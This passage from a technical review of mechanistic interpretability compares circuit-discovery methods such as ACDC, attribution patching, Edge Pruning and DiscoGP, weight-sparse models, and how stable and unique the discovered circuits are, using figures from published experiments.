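The factor of 16 partly reflects the method, which measures a circuit's size in connections but searches for the circuit by removing whole neurons and channels. If a circuit in a dense model keeps ten neurons in one layer and ten channels they write to, all 100 weights between them count toward its size, even if only a few matter. Small circuits can also overlap. Gao and colleagues report that some concepts in the more complex circuits are still spread over several components that also do other work, although less so than in dense models.

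In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) later studied what single weights do across all kinds of text. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, restoring it only where the rule did not apply undid at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

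| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model of Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the same architecture and stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories give the fairest comparison. Their difference suggests that sparse training gives more weights a single identifiable use, though most of the remaining weights still have none that this method can find. Removing one weight from a dense model usually changes very little, which also makes it harder to establish a reliable rule. Specialisation in individual weights doesn't show that they form larger modules.

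Limiting how many neurons can be active at once can also make the parts of a language model more specialised, without sparse wiring. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, left the weights dense but allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each feedforward block to be active at a time. They had a language model describe what activates a neuron and then use the description to predict whether the neuron would be active on new text. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a dense model of the same width, 60.5% for a narrower dense model with the same error, and 50% for guessing.

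Gao and colleagues estimate that models with sparse weights need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability. For a fixed total number of weights, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Increasing the total while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Gao and colleagues also had difficulty keeping circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A survey published a year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes the same limit on size as unsolved.

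Because these models were trained under a constraint, they also do not show what an ordinary dense model contains. To begin linking sparse and dense models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with maps that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type (single or double) and mapped the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. This suggests that the dense model represents the same information, but it is not evidence that a separate part of the model holds it.

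### Whether the task has parts to separate

Of the three proposed causes, separate wiring has the weakest support. Golechha and colleagues made the wiring almost completely separate without gaining specialisation, and Béna and Goodman found only weak specialisation until the two halves of their networks were nearly disconnected. Sparsity has better support, since it increased specialisation in Shi and colleagues' networks without anyone choosing groups in advance. But all those networks learned tasks that the experimenters had already divided into rules.

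Filan and colleagues got different results on two tasks when they combined an L1 penalty with pruning. On MNIST, the networks had far higher n-cuts than their shuffles. On the task of computing 512 polynomials from a few shared terms, the average n-cut was 6.67, compared with 8.47 for the shuffles, and all five networks had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles. One explanation is that penalizing connections produces clusters when the task has parts that need little contact with each other, as in the example of the two channels. But the tasks differ in other ways too, and the penalty made the networks much worse at the polynomials, with a test error of 0.19 instead of 0.02.

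Clusters can form in the wiring without task structure, because networks that memorised random labels also had them. Task structure may matter more for function. *Task-structured modularity emerges in artificial networks and aligns with brain architecture* (Shi et al., 2026) links modules in recurrent networks to the demands of the tasks, the network's capacity and how its connections grow. That would make sparsity one of several conditions that act together.

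The existing experiments can't separate the effects of these conditions. Shi and colleagues varied the penalty but always used tasks made of distinct rules. Filan and colleagues used different tasks, but they measured only the wiring. A better test would train networks at several penalty strengths on two equally difficult tasks, one with independent parts and one without. Removing the resulting groups would show whether sparsity produces specialised groups by itself or only when the task has independent parts.

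## Masked subnetworks compared with causally identified circuits

Gao and colleagues found their nine-connection circuit in a model they had trained to have few connections. Most circuits come from ordinary language models, where researchers find them by causal intervention. They change a signal inside the model and observe the effect on its output. Circuits and masked subnetworks are both small parts of a network that account for one behaviour. But causal intervention and masking remove different things and replace them with different values, so they can pick out quite different parts of the same model.

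### The model as a graph of components

In the computation graph of a transformer, the nodes are whole attention heads and feedforward blocks, together with the input and the output. Each component takes in the sum of all earlier results through the residual stream. If y₀ is the embedded input and y₁, y₂ and so on are the results of earlier components, component i computes

yᵢ = fᵢ(y₀ + y₁ + … + yᵢ₋₁).

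Each term in this sum is a connection, or edge, from an earlier component to component i. Researchers often give each head's queries, keys and values separate incoming connections. GPT-2-small then has about 32,000 connections, compared with more than 100 million weights.

Removing a connection has a different effect from removing a weight. Connections describe the routes between components, while weights also describe what happens inside them. Suppose two heads add u and v to the same entry of the residual stream, and a later component multiplies that entry by 2, which gives 2(u + v). Removing the connection from the first head to this component changes the result to 2v. Setting the weight of 2 to zero removes both u and v. Setting the weight with which the first head writes u to zero removes u for every later component, not just this one.

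### Finding a circuit by replacing signals

To find a circuit for the names task, researchers pair each prompt with a corrupted version that has different names. They run the model on the corrupted prompt and save every signal. They then run it on the original prompt, replace the signal on one connection with the saved one, and see whether the prediction changes.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this search with an algorithm called ACDC:

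1. Start with the whole graph and work backwards from the output, one component at a time.
2. For each connection into the current component, insert the corrupted signal, while keeping the replacements made so far.
3. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the reduced graph. If it rises by less than a threshold τ, remove the connection for good. Otherwise, restore it.
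4. The connections that remain at the end form the circuit.

One test of ACDC used sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2-small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 connections, all of which researchers had already found by hand, and these included all five types of component in the researchers' circuit. The algorithm was less reliable in other tests, where it tended to miss heads that make the right answer less likely. On one task, the result depended on the order in which it tested the connections.

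ACDC is slow because it needs a separate run of the model for every connection. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It multiplies the difference between the corrupted and normal values of each signal by the output's sensitivity to that signal, which takes only two forward passes and one backward pass (*Unboxing the Black Box*, 2025). *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applies the method to connections and keeps the k connections with the largest scores.

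Scoring connections separately can fail when either one is enough to produce the output. Suppose an output equals u + v but cannot exceed 10, and both signals are 10 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Replacing either signal alone leaves the output at 10. Attribution patching gives both a score of zero, because a small change has no effect when u + v is 20. A circuit built from these scores omits both connections and outputs 0. ACDC removes one connection and then keeps the other, because removing it as well would change the output.

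A later version of attribution patching uses integrated gradients, averaging the sensitivity over several points between the corrupted and normal signals. In the example, the sensitivity is 1 over the first half of that range and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5 and each connection gets a score with a magnitude of 5.

The main differences from a weight mask are:

| | Weight mask | ACDC or attribution patching |
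|---|---|---|
| Removes | Single weights | Connections between components |
| Replaces them with | Zero | The signal from another input |
| Selects | All weights together, by training | Connections one at a time, or by separate scores |
| Can establish | The remaining weights can perform the task alone | The remaining connections carry the difference between two inputs |
| Leaves open | Whether the full model performs the task this way | Whether the circuit would work without signals from the rest of the model |

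### Learning a mask over connections

Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, introduced, combines the two approaches. It trains a mask, but over connections, and fills the gaps with corrupted signals. If z is the mask entry for a connection, the later component receives

z × normal signal + (1 − z) × corrupted signal.

Each component receives a weighted average of two signals, with the mask entry setting the weights. If the signals are 8 and 2 and the mask entry is 0.25, the component receives 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 2 = 3.5. Training uses hard-concrete gates to learn a mask that lowers the KL divergence from the full model and approaches a target size. A threshold then turns every entry into 0 or 1. The method needs extra memory because it stores each component's output separately instead of adding the outputs together.

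Bhaskar and colleagues compared circuits for the names task in GPT-2-small that kept about 3.4% of the connections:

| Method | KL divergence, 200 prompts | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | – | – |
| Attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of 0.69, so only Edge Pruning did better than chance at this size. The methods performed much more similarly on simpler tasks, such as choosing between "he" and "she".

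Edge Pruning also works on much larger models. In CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million connections, Bhaskar and colleagues searched for circuits that evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and False". When the prompt contained only instructions, a circuit of 1,041 connections scored 79%, compared with 82% for the full model. When it contained worked examples, a circuit of 1,464 connections scored 87%, compared with 89%. The two circuits shared 653 connections, which alone scored 73% with instructions and 68% with worked examples.

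These circuits still run inside the full model, however, and the other 99.96% of the connections carry signals computed from a different expression. Bhaskar and colleagues also warn that a circuit can match the model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes them.

### Searching for a named quantity

ACDC and Edge Pruning start from a behaviour and leave researchers to work out what each part of the circuit computes, whereas circuit probing starts from a quantity that the model might compute. It learns a mask over the neurons of one block, so that the block's outputs are similar for inputs with the same value of that quantity. Its "circuit" is therefore part of a single block rather than a route from input to output.

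Circuit probing can help to decide which of two possible algorithms a network uses. Lepori and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to compute a² − b² modulo 113, which it could do either by subtracting b² from a² or by multiplying a + b by a − b. Circuit probing found a² and −b² in the attention block but not a + b or a − b, and other methods gave the same result.

A second experiment tested for reuse and specialisation together. Both of its tasks needed the remainder of a after division by 29. Task 1 also needed the remainder of b after division by 31, and task 2 that of c after division by 23. Removing the circuits gave these accuracies:

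| Circuit removed | Task used to find it | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder of a | Task 1 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Remainder of a | Task 2 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Remainder of b | Task 1 | 3.2% | 28.1% |
| Remainder of c | Task 2 | 48% | 4.8% |

The last two rows show a double dissociation, although each removal also considerably damaged the other task. The first two rows are consistent with both tasks reusing one computation of a's remainder, but the results would be the same if the removed weights did anything else that both tasks needed. Lepori and colleagues also restricted the removal to the one weight matrix where the circuits for b and c differed, which they had identified by inspecting the finished masks.

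Using circuit probing, Lepori and colleagues found a circuit in the layer 6 attention block of GPT-2-small that helps match a verb to a singular or plural subject. They trained the mask on sentences with one distracting noun, as in "the keys to the cabinet", but removing the circuit also impaired the model on sentences with two. They found no such circuit in GPT-2 Medium, but they caution that a failed search doesn't show that a model does not compute a quantity. Replacing signals inside a model lets researchers insert a different value of the quantity and check whether the answer changes as expected, which they can't do with circuit probing.

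### Masking weights and connections together

A weight mask can be very sparse and still leave the graph almost intact, because a component disappears only when it loses all its weights. In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) measured this on grammar tasks in GPT-2-small. A weight mask with 96.5% accuracy kept 3.2% of the weights but 73% of the components and every connection. They therefore developed DiscoGP, which learns one mask over weights and another over connections. It kept 3.1% of the weights, 17% of the components and 3.0% of the connections, with 98.0% accuracy.

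In the latest version of this work, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, call the result a sheaf. A sheaf is a set of weights and connections that can perform a task alone, with everything else set to zero. DiscoGP samples both masks in the same way as Csordás and colleagues and trains them with three losses:

- The fidelity loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the masked network gives to the full model's answer.
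- The completeness loss is −(log q₁ + … + log q_K)/K, where q₁ to q_K are the probabilities that the network gives to the K possible answers under the inverted masks. It is lowest when all the answers are equally likely.
- The sparsity loss is the average keep-probability of the weights plus the average keep-probability of the connections.

DiscoGP adds up the first two losses over the examples and minimises

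loss = fidelity + λ_c × completeness + λ_s × sparsity.

For the names task, which has two possible answers, the completeness loss is 0.69 if the rest of the network assigns each name a probability of 0.5, and 1.20 if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, whichever name is right. After training, the method deletes components that have no weights left and connections that no longer lead to the output.

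Yu and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-2-small by setting everything outside each circuit or sheaf to zero. Chance is 50% for the grammar and names tasks and close to zero for facts, such as the capital of a country. The accuracies were:

| Task | ACDC | Attribution patching | Connection mask | Weight mask | DiscoGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of "herself" or "himself" | 83.3% | 89.3% | 88.4% | 97.1% | 98.5% |
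| Number of "herself" or "themselves" | 81.0% | 95.3% | 87.9% | 97.7% | 99.7% |
| Noun after "this" or "those" | 85.3% | 85.7% | 83.7% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Same, irregular nouns | 62.7% | 60.0% | 67.1% | 94.3% | 95.8% |
| Same, with an adjective | 82.4% | 83.5% | 50.3% | 94.7% | 95.5% |
| Same, irregular with an adjective | 50.2% | 60.7% | 56.3% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| Names | 51.6% | 58.3% | 100% | 98.4% | 100% |
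| Facts | 1.0% | 0.9% | 90.4% | 91.8% | 93.1% |

The ACDC and attribution circuits kept all the weights and between 2.5% and 9.9% of the connections. DiscoGP kept at most 2.8% of the weights and between 1.7% and 6.2% of the connections. The weight mask alone achieves most of DiscoGP's accuracy advantage over ACDC. DiscoGP mainly improves on the weight mask by producing a much simpler graph.

The ACDC circuit for facts scores almost zero by itself, although the full model answered all these questions correctly. ACDC's 51.6% on names is also at chance. Removing the ACDC circuit for names from the full model left it at chance too, with 50.6%. This suggests that the circuit is necessary but not sufficient. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen connections would show whether the model fails regardless of which ones are removed.

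Sheaves also combine fairly well. When Yu and colleagues kept everything in either of two grammar sheaves, accuracy on the individual tasks was 80% to 100%, compared with 95% to 100% for single sheaves. By contrast, unions of circuits in Mondorf and colleagues' experiments sometimes lost an ability altogether.

The connections in the sheaves for the two "herself" tasks have an IoU of 18%, compared with about 1% for random masks of these sizes. Their weights have an IoU of 0.9%, barely above the 0.7% expected by chance. Yu and colleagues suggest that connections guide a task while weights store the information it needs. But the connections in each of these sheaves also have an IoU of 15 or 16% with those in the sheaf for nouns after "this" or "those", so many of the shared connections are probably not specific to "herself".

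### Zeros or signals from another input

Yu and colleagues argue that a circuit is rarely worth finding if it can't work alone. In their view, replacing signals makes circuits look better than they are, because the replaced signals still carry much of the original information. They compared the normal signal on each connection with its replacement, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two signals point in the same direction:

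| Task | Average signal | Corrupted prompt | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.878 | 0.907 | 0.582 |
| Names | 0.943 | 0.996 | 0.597 |
| Facts | 0.951 | 0.960 | 0.556 |

High similarity does not show that the information about the answer survives. Suppose a signal is (10, 1) when the answer is Mary and (10, −1) when it is John. The cosine similarity between the two is 0.98, but the only entry that distinguishes the names has the opposite sign. A good corrupted prompt should produce a similar pattern, because it changes the information under study and little else.

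The unchanged part can still make a circuit look self-sufficient. Suppose one connection carries 10 on every prompt and makes the model answer with a name, while another carries 1 or −1 and determines which name. Replacing that 10 with the value from another prompt changes nothing, so ACDC leaves the connection out. The resulting circuit always picks the right name as long as the missing connection carries 10, but if that connection is set to zero, the model doesn't give a name at all. The circuit explains the choice between the names but not why the model answers with a name, and something similar could explain the failure on facts.

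Critics object that zeroing pushes a network into states it never otherwise enters. Conmy and colleagues cite this argument for replacing signals instead, and Li and Janson's distinction between deleting information and giving later components misleading input supports it. Yu and colleagues reply that zeroing is the only replacement that completely removes a part's information, and that poor results under zeroing reflect flaws in the circuits. Training a mask with zeros could still produce a solution that relies on the unusual state and that the full model doesn't use.

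An experiment by Conmy and colleagues suggests that learning a mask can partly produce a behavior that the network itself lacks. They ran their search methods on a reset network, which no longer had the ability they were studying. Learned masks that replaced activations with zeros could still bring the network's predictions closer to the target, and masks that replaced them with activations from corrupted inputs could do so to some extent. Every method did better on the trained network, so the masks also depended on what the network had learned.

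When Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on tiny transformers that a compiler had built from known programs, it recovered the circuits perfectly when signals were replaced with zeros but did badly when they were replaced with corrupted signals. Zero probably means that a signal is absent in such a network, but it may be an extreme value in a trained language model.

### Benchmarks and the choice of test

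The comparison by Yu and colleagues favours methods that use zeros during the search, because DiscoGP trained under the test conditions, while ACDC and attribution patching chose connections using replaced signals. They also report a test on names that used averages, in which DiscoGP scored 100% and ACDC 51.6%. However, all the ACDC figures for that test also appear in the results for zeros, two of them under a different task, so they may have been copied by mistake.

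Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark that uses corrupted signals instead. It measures how strongly a model prefers the right answer to the answer for the corrupted prompt. If m is this preference, the faithfulness of a circuit is

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty)),

where "empty" means that every connection carries its corrupted signal. If m is 4 for the full model, −4 for the empty circuit and 2 for the circuit, f is 6/8, or 0.75. The main score is the average distance between f and 1 over circuits of every size, so 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to use a known circuit and measured how well each method ranked its connections above the others. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5.

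| Method | Names, GPT-2-small | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Replacing each connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Same, with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Learned connection mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

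Measuring each connection's effect exactly often gave worse results than estimating it. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for the exact method because it is slow, and measuring connections separately misses what happens when many change together. The learned mask accounts for these combined effects, but it was not the best method overall and needed too much memory for the larger models.

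Attribution patching is therefore almost perfect on the names task in GPT-2-small in this benchmark, but scores 58.3% on the same task and model in the comparison by Yu and colleagues. The choice of replacement signal explains part of the difference. The benchmark tests circuits with corrupted signals, and attribution patching scored 0.03 when it searched with corrupted signals and 0.29 when it searched with averages (lower is better). In each benchmark, a search thus scores better when it uses the same replacement as the test.

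Circuit size probably explains another part of the difference. Half of the benchmark's score comes from circuits that keep at least 50% of the connections. Even if circuits that keep less than 3% recovered nothing, they would add only about 0.03 to the score. Yu and colleagues tested circuits of roughly this size, as did Bhaskar and colleagues, who found that attribution patching did badly even with corrupted signals.

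Later methods mostly improve how connections are chosen. In a competition based on the benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). An entry by Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), kept connections whose scores were consistent across resampled data. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) used attribution patching to narrow the search and then applied Edge Pruning. This was 46% faster than the baseline methods and equally faithful. It also kept the names task's inhibition heads, which attribution patching drops from very small circuits.

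*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) concluded that optimising all connections together tends to beat ACDC and attribution patching, although methods that do this normally replace removed signals with zeros when testing a circuit. It also found several very different circuits for the same task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise reports that learned masks usually give sparser circuits. *CircuitKIT* (2026) offers 13 search methods in one toolkit, and its definition of faithfulness allows removed signals to be replaced with zeros, averages or signals from other inputs. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless researchers state which replacement they used.

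## Whether the modules found are stable and unique

A subnetwork that performs a task well is not necessarily *the* part of the network that performs it. Repeating the same search, or running it with new examples or slightly different settings, should return much the same subnetwork. No very different subnetwork should do equally well. If the finding is about more than one particular set of weights, a similar part should also appear after training the network again. A subnetwork can pass any one of these tests and fail the others.

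### Repeating the same search

Csordás and colleagues trained masks repeatedly on CIFAR-10. Over 100 comparisons between them, the average intersection over union (IoU) was 0.933. Random masks would agree this closely only if they kept about 97% of the weights. The masks of Lepori and colleagues were less consistent, and the three masks for "number" in one ResNet-50 had few weights in common.

Searches for circuits in GPT-2-small vary even more. Chen and colleagues ran DiscoGP, which learns masks to find parts that work alone, twice on the names task with different random seeds, masking only connections and not weights. Both circuits scored 100%, but their IoU was 0.185. On the other tasks, the IoU was between 0.197 and 0.264. Random sets of about this size would have an IoU of roughly 0.015, so the circuits overlap far more than expected by chance but still differ in most of their connections.

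Over 20 runs on the names task, the circuits averaged 987 connections. Only 20 connections appeared in every circuit, while 6,560 appeared in at least one. This comparison exaggerates the instability, because a connection with a 90% chance of appearing in each circuit has only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20.

How repeatable the circuits are also depends on what the search optimises. Edge Pruning normally trains a circuit to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word. On the names task, the least similar pair of circuits trained this way had an IoU of 0.34. When Chen and colleagues trained circuits only to choose the right name, the lowest IoU fell to 0.064, probably because more circuits can meet this looser target.

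ACDC uses no random numbers, but it tests the attention heads within a layer in an arbitrary order. Changing this order gave circuits with 353 connections on average, of which 174 were common to all the circuits.

### New examples and new wording

Most searches average each connection's importance over a sample of prompts and keep the connections with the largest averages. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that the resulting circuit is an estimate from that sample, and that researchers rarely report how uncertain it is.

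The exact importance of every connection in GPT-2-small, calculated separately for each prompt of the names task, varied widely from prompt to prompt. Estimating importance with attribution patching adds error, and choosing which connections to keep can amplify small differences. If two connections have average scores of 0.51 and 0.49 and only one fits in the circuit, a shift of 0.03 in either score can change which one is kept.

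Méloux and colleagues then repeated the search on 100 resampled versions of the data. In other tests, they changed the wording of the prompts, the replacement signals or the averaging method. The models were GPT-2-small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Nearly every kind of change produced substantially different circuits.

Larger samples should help with some of this. If a connection's importance has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, its average over 1,000 independent prompts has a standard deviation of about 0.03. But more prompts with the same wording can't show which connections matter for another wording.

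Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied these two problems separately. To reduce the variation between samples, they changed how attribution patching with integrated gradients scores a connection. Suppose the input moves from the corrupted prompt to the normal one in two steps, and a connection's signal rises from 0 to 8 in the first and from 8 to 10 in the second. The output rises with the signal up to 8, then stays constant.

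The output's sensitivity is 1 in the first step and 0 in the second. Integrated gradients multiply the total change of 10 by the average sensitivity of 0.5, which gives 5. The new method, CEAP, multiplies the change in each step by the sensitivity in that step:

8 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 8,

which is the actual change in the output. Wu and colleagues prove that when an output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always ranks the branches by how much replacing each one would change the output. Integrated gradients do not.

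CEAP and integrated gradients were each used to find circuits from four samples of 1,000 prompts, in four models with up to 2.8 billion weights. Across samples, CEAP's circuits overlapped as much as those from integrated gradients, and sometimes more, while reproducing the model's behaviour about equally well.

Circuits also vary with wording because sentences with different templates can have different circuits. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 sentences that tested whether GPT-2-small matches verbs to their subjects, and found a circuit for each sentence separately. The circuits formed two groups according to the sentences' templates, and they overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. A circuit averaged over both groups therefore depends on the mix of templates in the data. Training models with sparse weights did not clearly solve the problem.

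### A guarantee against small changes in the data

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, developed a procedure that keeps only parts that survive small changes to the examples. It works with any search method:

1. Make a smaller dataset by deleting each example with probability p.
2. Run the search on it and record which components it selects.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Keep a component if the votes show, with high statistical confidence, that its chance of selection is above a threshold τ. Reject it if its chance of exclusion is above τ. Otherwise, abstain, which also leaves it out of the circuit.

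The guarantee covers r edits to the original dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. With probability pʳ, the random deletions remove every example involved in the edits, so the search receives the same data as before. The edits can therefore change a component's chance of selection by at most 1 − pʳ. If this chance starts above τ, it stays above one half as long as

τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 0.5, or r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log p.

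For images, Anani and colleagues used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. One edit can lower the chance of selection from 0.95 to 0.55 at worst, which is still a majority. Two edits could lower it to 0.31, so the guarantee covers only one edit to a set of 50 images.

For language tasks, they set p as high as 0.99, which extends the guarantee to as many as 59 edits. But these tasks had only 100 prompts each for the search, so at that setting the guarantee applies to the combined vote of many searches that each received one prompt on average.

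The theorem is also slightly stronger than its proof supports. It states that the decision about a component stays the same after the edits, but the proof shows only that the majority stays the same. A component whose chance of selection fell from 0.95 to 0.55 would keep its majority, but a new run with the same threshold would abstain and leave it out.

The certified circuits were smaller than ordinary ones. On the names task in GPT-2-small, certified circuits reached 100% accuracy with 12.9% of the connections, compared with 30.0% for ordinary circuits. In ResNet-101, certified circuits for ImageNet classes kept 34% of the channels and reached 95% accuracy, while ordinary circuits kept 70% and reached 83%.

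The image accuracies are hard to interpret because Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class. A circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would score 100% on the crocodile images. This may be why the circuits scored higher than the full network, which scored 78% on the same images. On a set of deliberately difficult photographs, the certified circuits scored 94% and the full network scored 7%.

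Anani and colleagues also report that certified circuits converge across random seeds, which is expected because each circuit combines 1,000 searches. The guarantee does not cover a different search method or a rewording of all the prompts, and it does not rule out another circuit that performs the task equally well.

### Why a repeatable result need not be unique

Suppose a network can perform a task by either of two separate routes, one with 10 connections and one with 12. A search that penalises size returns the smaller route every time, even if a few examples are changed, so repeated runs have an IoU of 1. The result is stable but not unique, because the larger route works just as well.

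A second search can find the other route if it adds a penalty for connections that the first search selected. If every connection has a penalty of 1, and those in the first result have an extra penalty of 1, the short route's total is 20 and the long route's is 12, so the search returns the long one.

Chen and colleagues added such a penalty to DiscoGP. If R is the set of connections found earlier and |E| is the total number of connections in the model, the new term is

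overlap loss = (sum of the keep-probabilities of the connections in R) / |E|.

On the names task in GPT-2-small, this gave two circuits that each scored 100% with every other connection set to zero. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289. They shared 96 connections (an IoU of 4.1%), about twice the roughly 46 that random sets of these sizes would share. On the other tasks, the IoU was between 5.1% and 11.0%, and both circuits scored above 91%.

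The two circuits for names overlap much more in their components than in their connections. The IoU of the attention heads and feedforward blocks they use is 64.2%. Much of the difference is therefore in how the circuits connect components, which a comparison of heads alone would miss.

Chen and colleagues argue that both circuits are active when the model runs normally, unlike backup heads that take over only after damage. Their tests do not establish this, because they ran each circuit with all other connections set to zero.

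Removing the first circuit from the full model also reduces accuracy to 46%, although 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remain. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or other connections left in the model interfere with the second circuit. Either way, the second circuit does not act as an independent backup. DiscoGP's completeness loss also makes such failures more likely.

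### A circuit with three connections

All the circuits might still share a small set of essential connections. To look for one, Chen and colleagues took the connections that many circuits for the names task had in common. A set of 11 scored over 90% on its own. Within this set, they found three connections that scored 86.7%. These form a path from the input to the first feedforward block, then to the values of one attention head in a late layer, and then to the output.

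None of the three is indispensable by itself, but the full model can't lose two of them:

| Removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| Any one connection | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two connections | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Guessing between the two names would score 50%, so with two connections missing, the model tends to choose the wrong name.

The small circuit probably doesn't work the way the larger names circuit does. Nothing in it reaches the head's queries or keys, so the names can't affect where the head attends. It could still solve the task by making every name it reads less likely, since the repeated name would count twice. The model's weights would then contain a simple method for the task, whether or not the full model relies on it.

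When Chen and colleagues prohibited all three connections, DiscoGP no longer found a circuit with more than 80% accuracy. It succeeded only after they split the prompts into those where the right answer is the first name in the sentence and those where it is the second. They conclude that the three connections seem essential only because the task combines two kinds of prompt. But a circuit for one kind can choose the name in a fixed position without detecting which name is repeated, so the result doesn't show that the model can solve the original task without these connections.

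### An argument from counting

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect many different circuits. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 connections out of 20. If the rounded outputs of the resulting circuits can take only 1,000 values, at least 185 circuits must share the same value. When enough circuits share a value, some pair of them must also have few connections in common.

The proof makes three assumptions. First, the components' outputs add up without the normalisation that real transformers apply between layers. Second, the effect of keeping several connections is roughly the sum of their separate effects. Third, the right answer leads the others by enough that small changes in the output don't displace it.

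The second assumption is doubtful for circuits that remove 97% of a model's connections, since such a large change is unlikely to have an additive effect. The counting argument also weakens as the number of prompts grows, because two circuits have to agree on all of them. In the simplified model used for the proof, a network the size of GPT-2-small has 156 removable parts, which allow 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. With 157 prompts and two possible outputs for each, there are more combinations of outputs than circuits, so the argument no longer guarantees that two circuits will match.

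A match also shows only that two circuits agree, and both could be wrong. The proof relies on a separate assumption that the circuits' outputs are close to the full model's. The experiments are therefore better evidence of non-uniqueness than the theorem.

### Different circuits with the same function

Two circuits that share few connections may still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. A model reads a string of words such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and should answer D. They divided words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a fifth condition with a natural mixture.

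For each condition, the researchers ran ACDC on three new sets of prompts in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. Circuits from the same word-frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, as would be expected if the models processed rare and common words differently.

To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions. They added those found for only one condition and measured the gain in accuracy, in percentage points:

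| Model | IoU, same band | IoU, different bands | Gain on own condition | Gain on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

Connections that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. In every model except the smallest, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all the accuracy of the full circuits. Circuits from the same band also worked on one another's data, even in Pythia-1.4b, where only 21 to 27% of the connections appeared in all three searches.

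To check that the method can detect real differences, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first symbol. Circuits for the same rule had an average IoU of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

The two rules in this check require different answers, so a circuit for one can't succeed at the other. In the main experiment, however, two different methods of copying would give the same answers, and circuits for them would transfer perfectly. The transfer results are good evidence that the circuits are not specialised by word frequency, but they don't prove that all the circuits copy in the same way.

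Bayat Makou and colleagues also exchanged activations between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the answer followed the inserted activation at least 94% of the time. The exchange worked best in late layers, where the model may already have found the answer. The result shows that the answer has a common format across bands, but it is weaker evidence about the steps that produced the answer.

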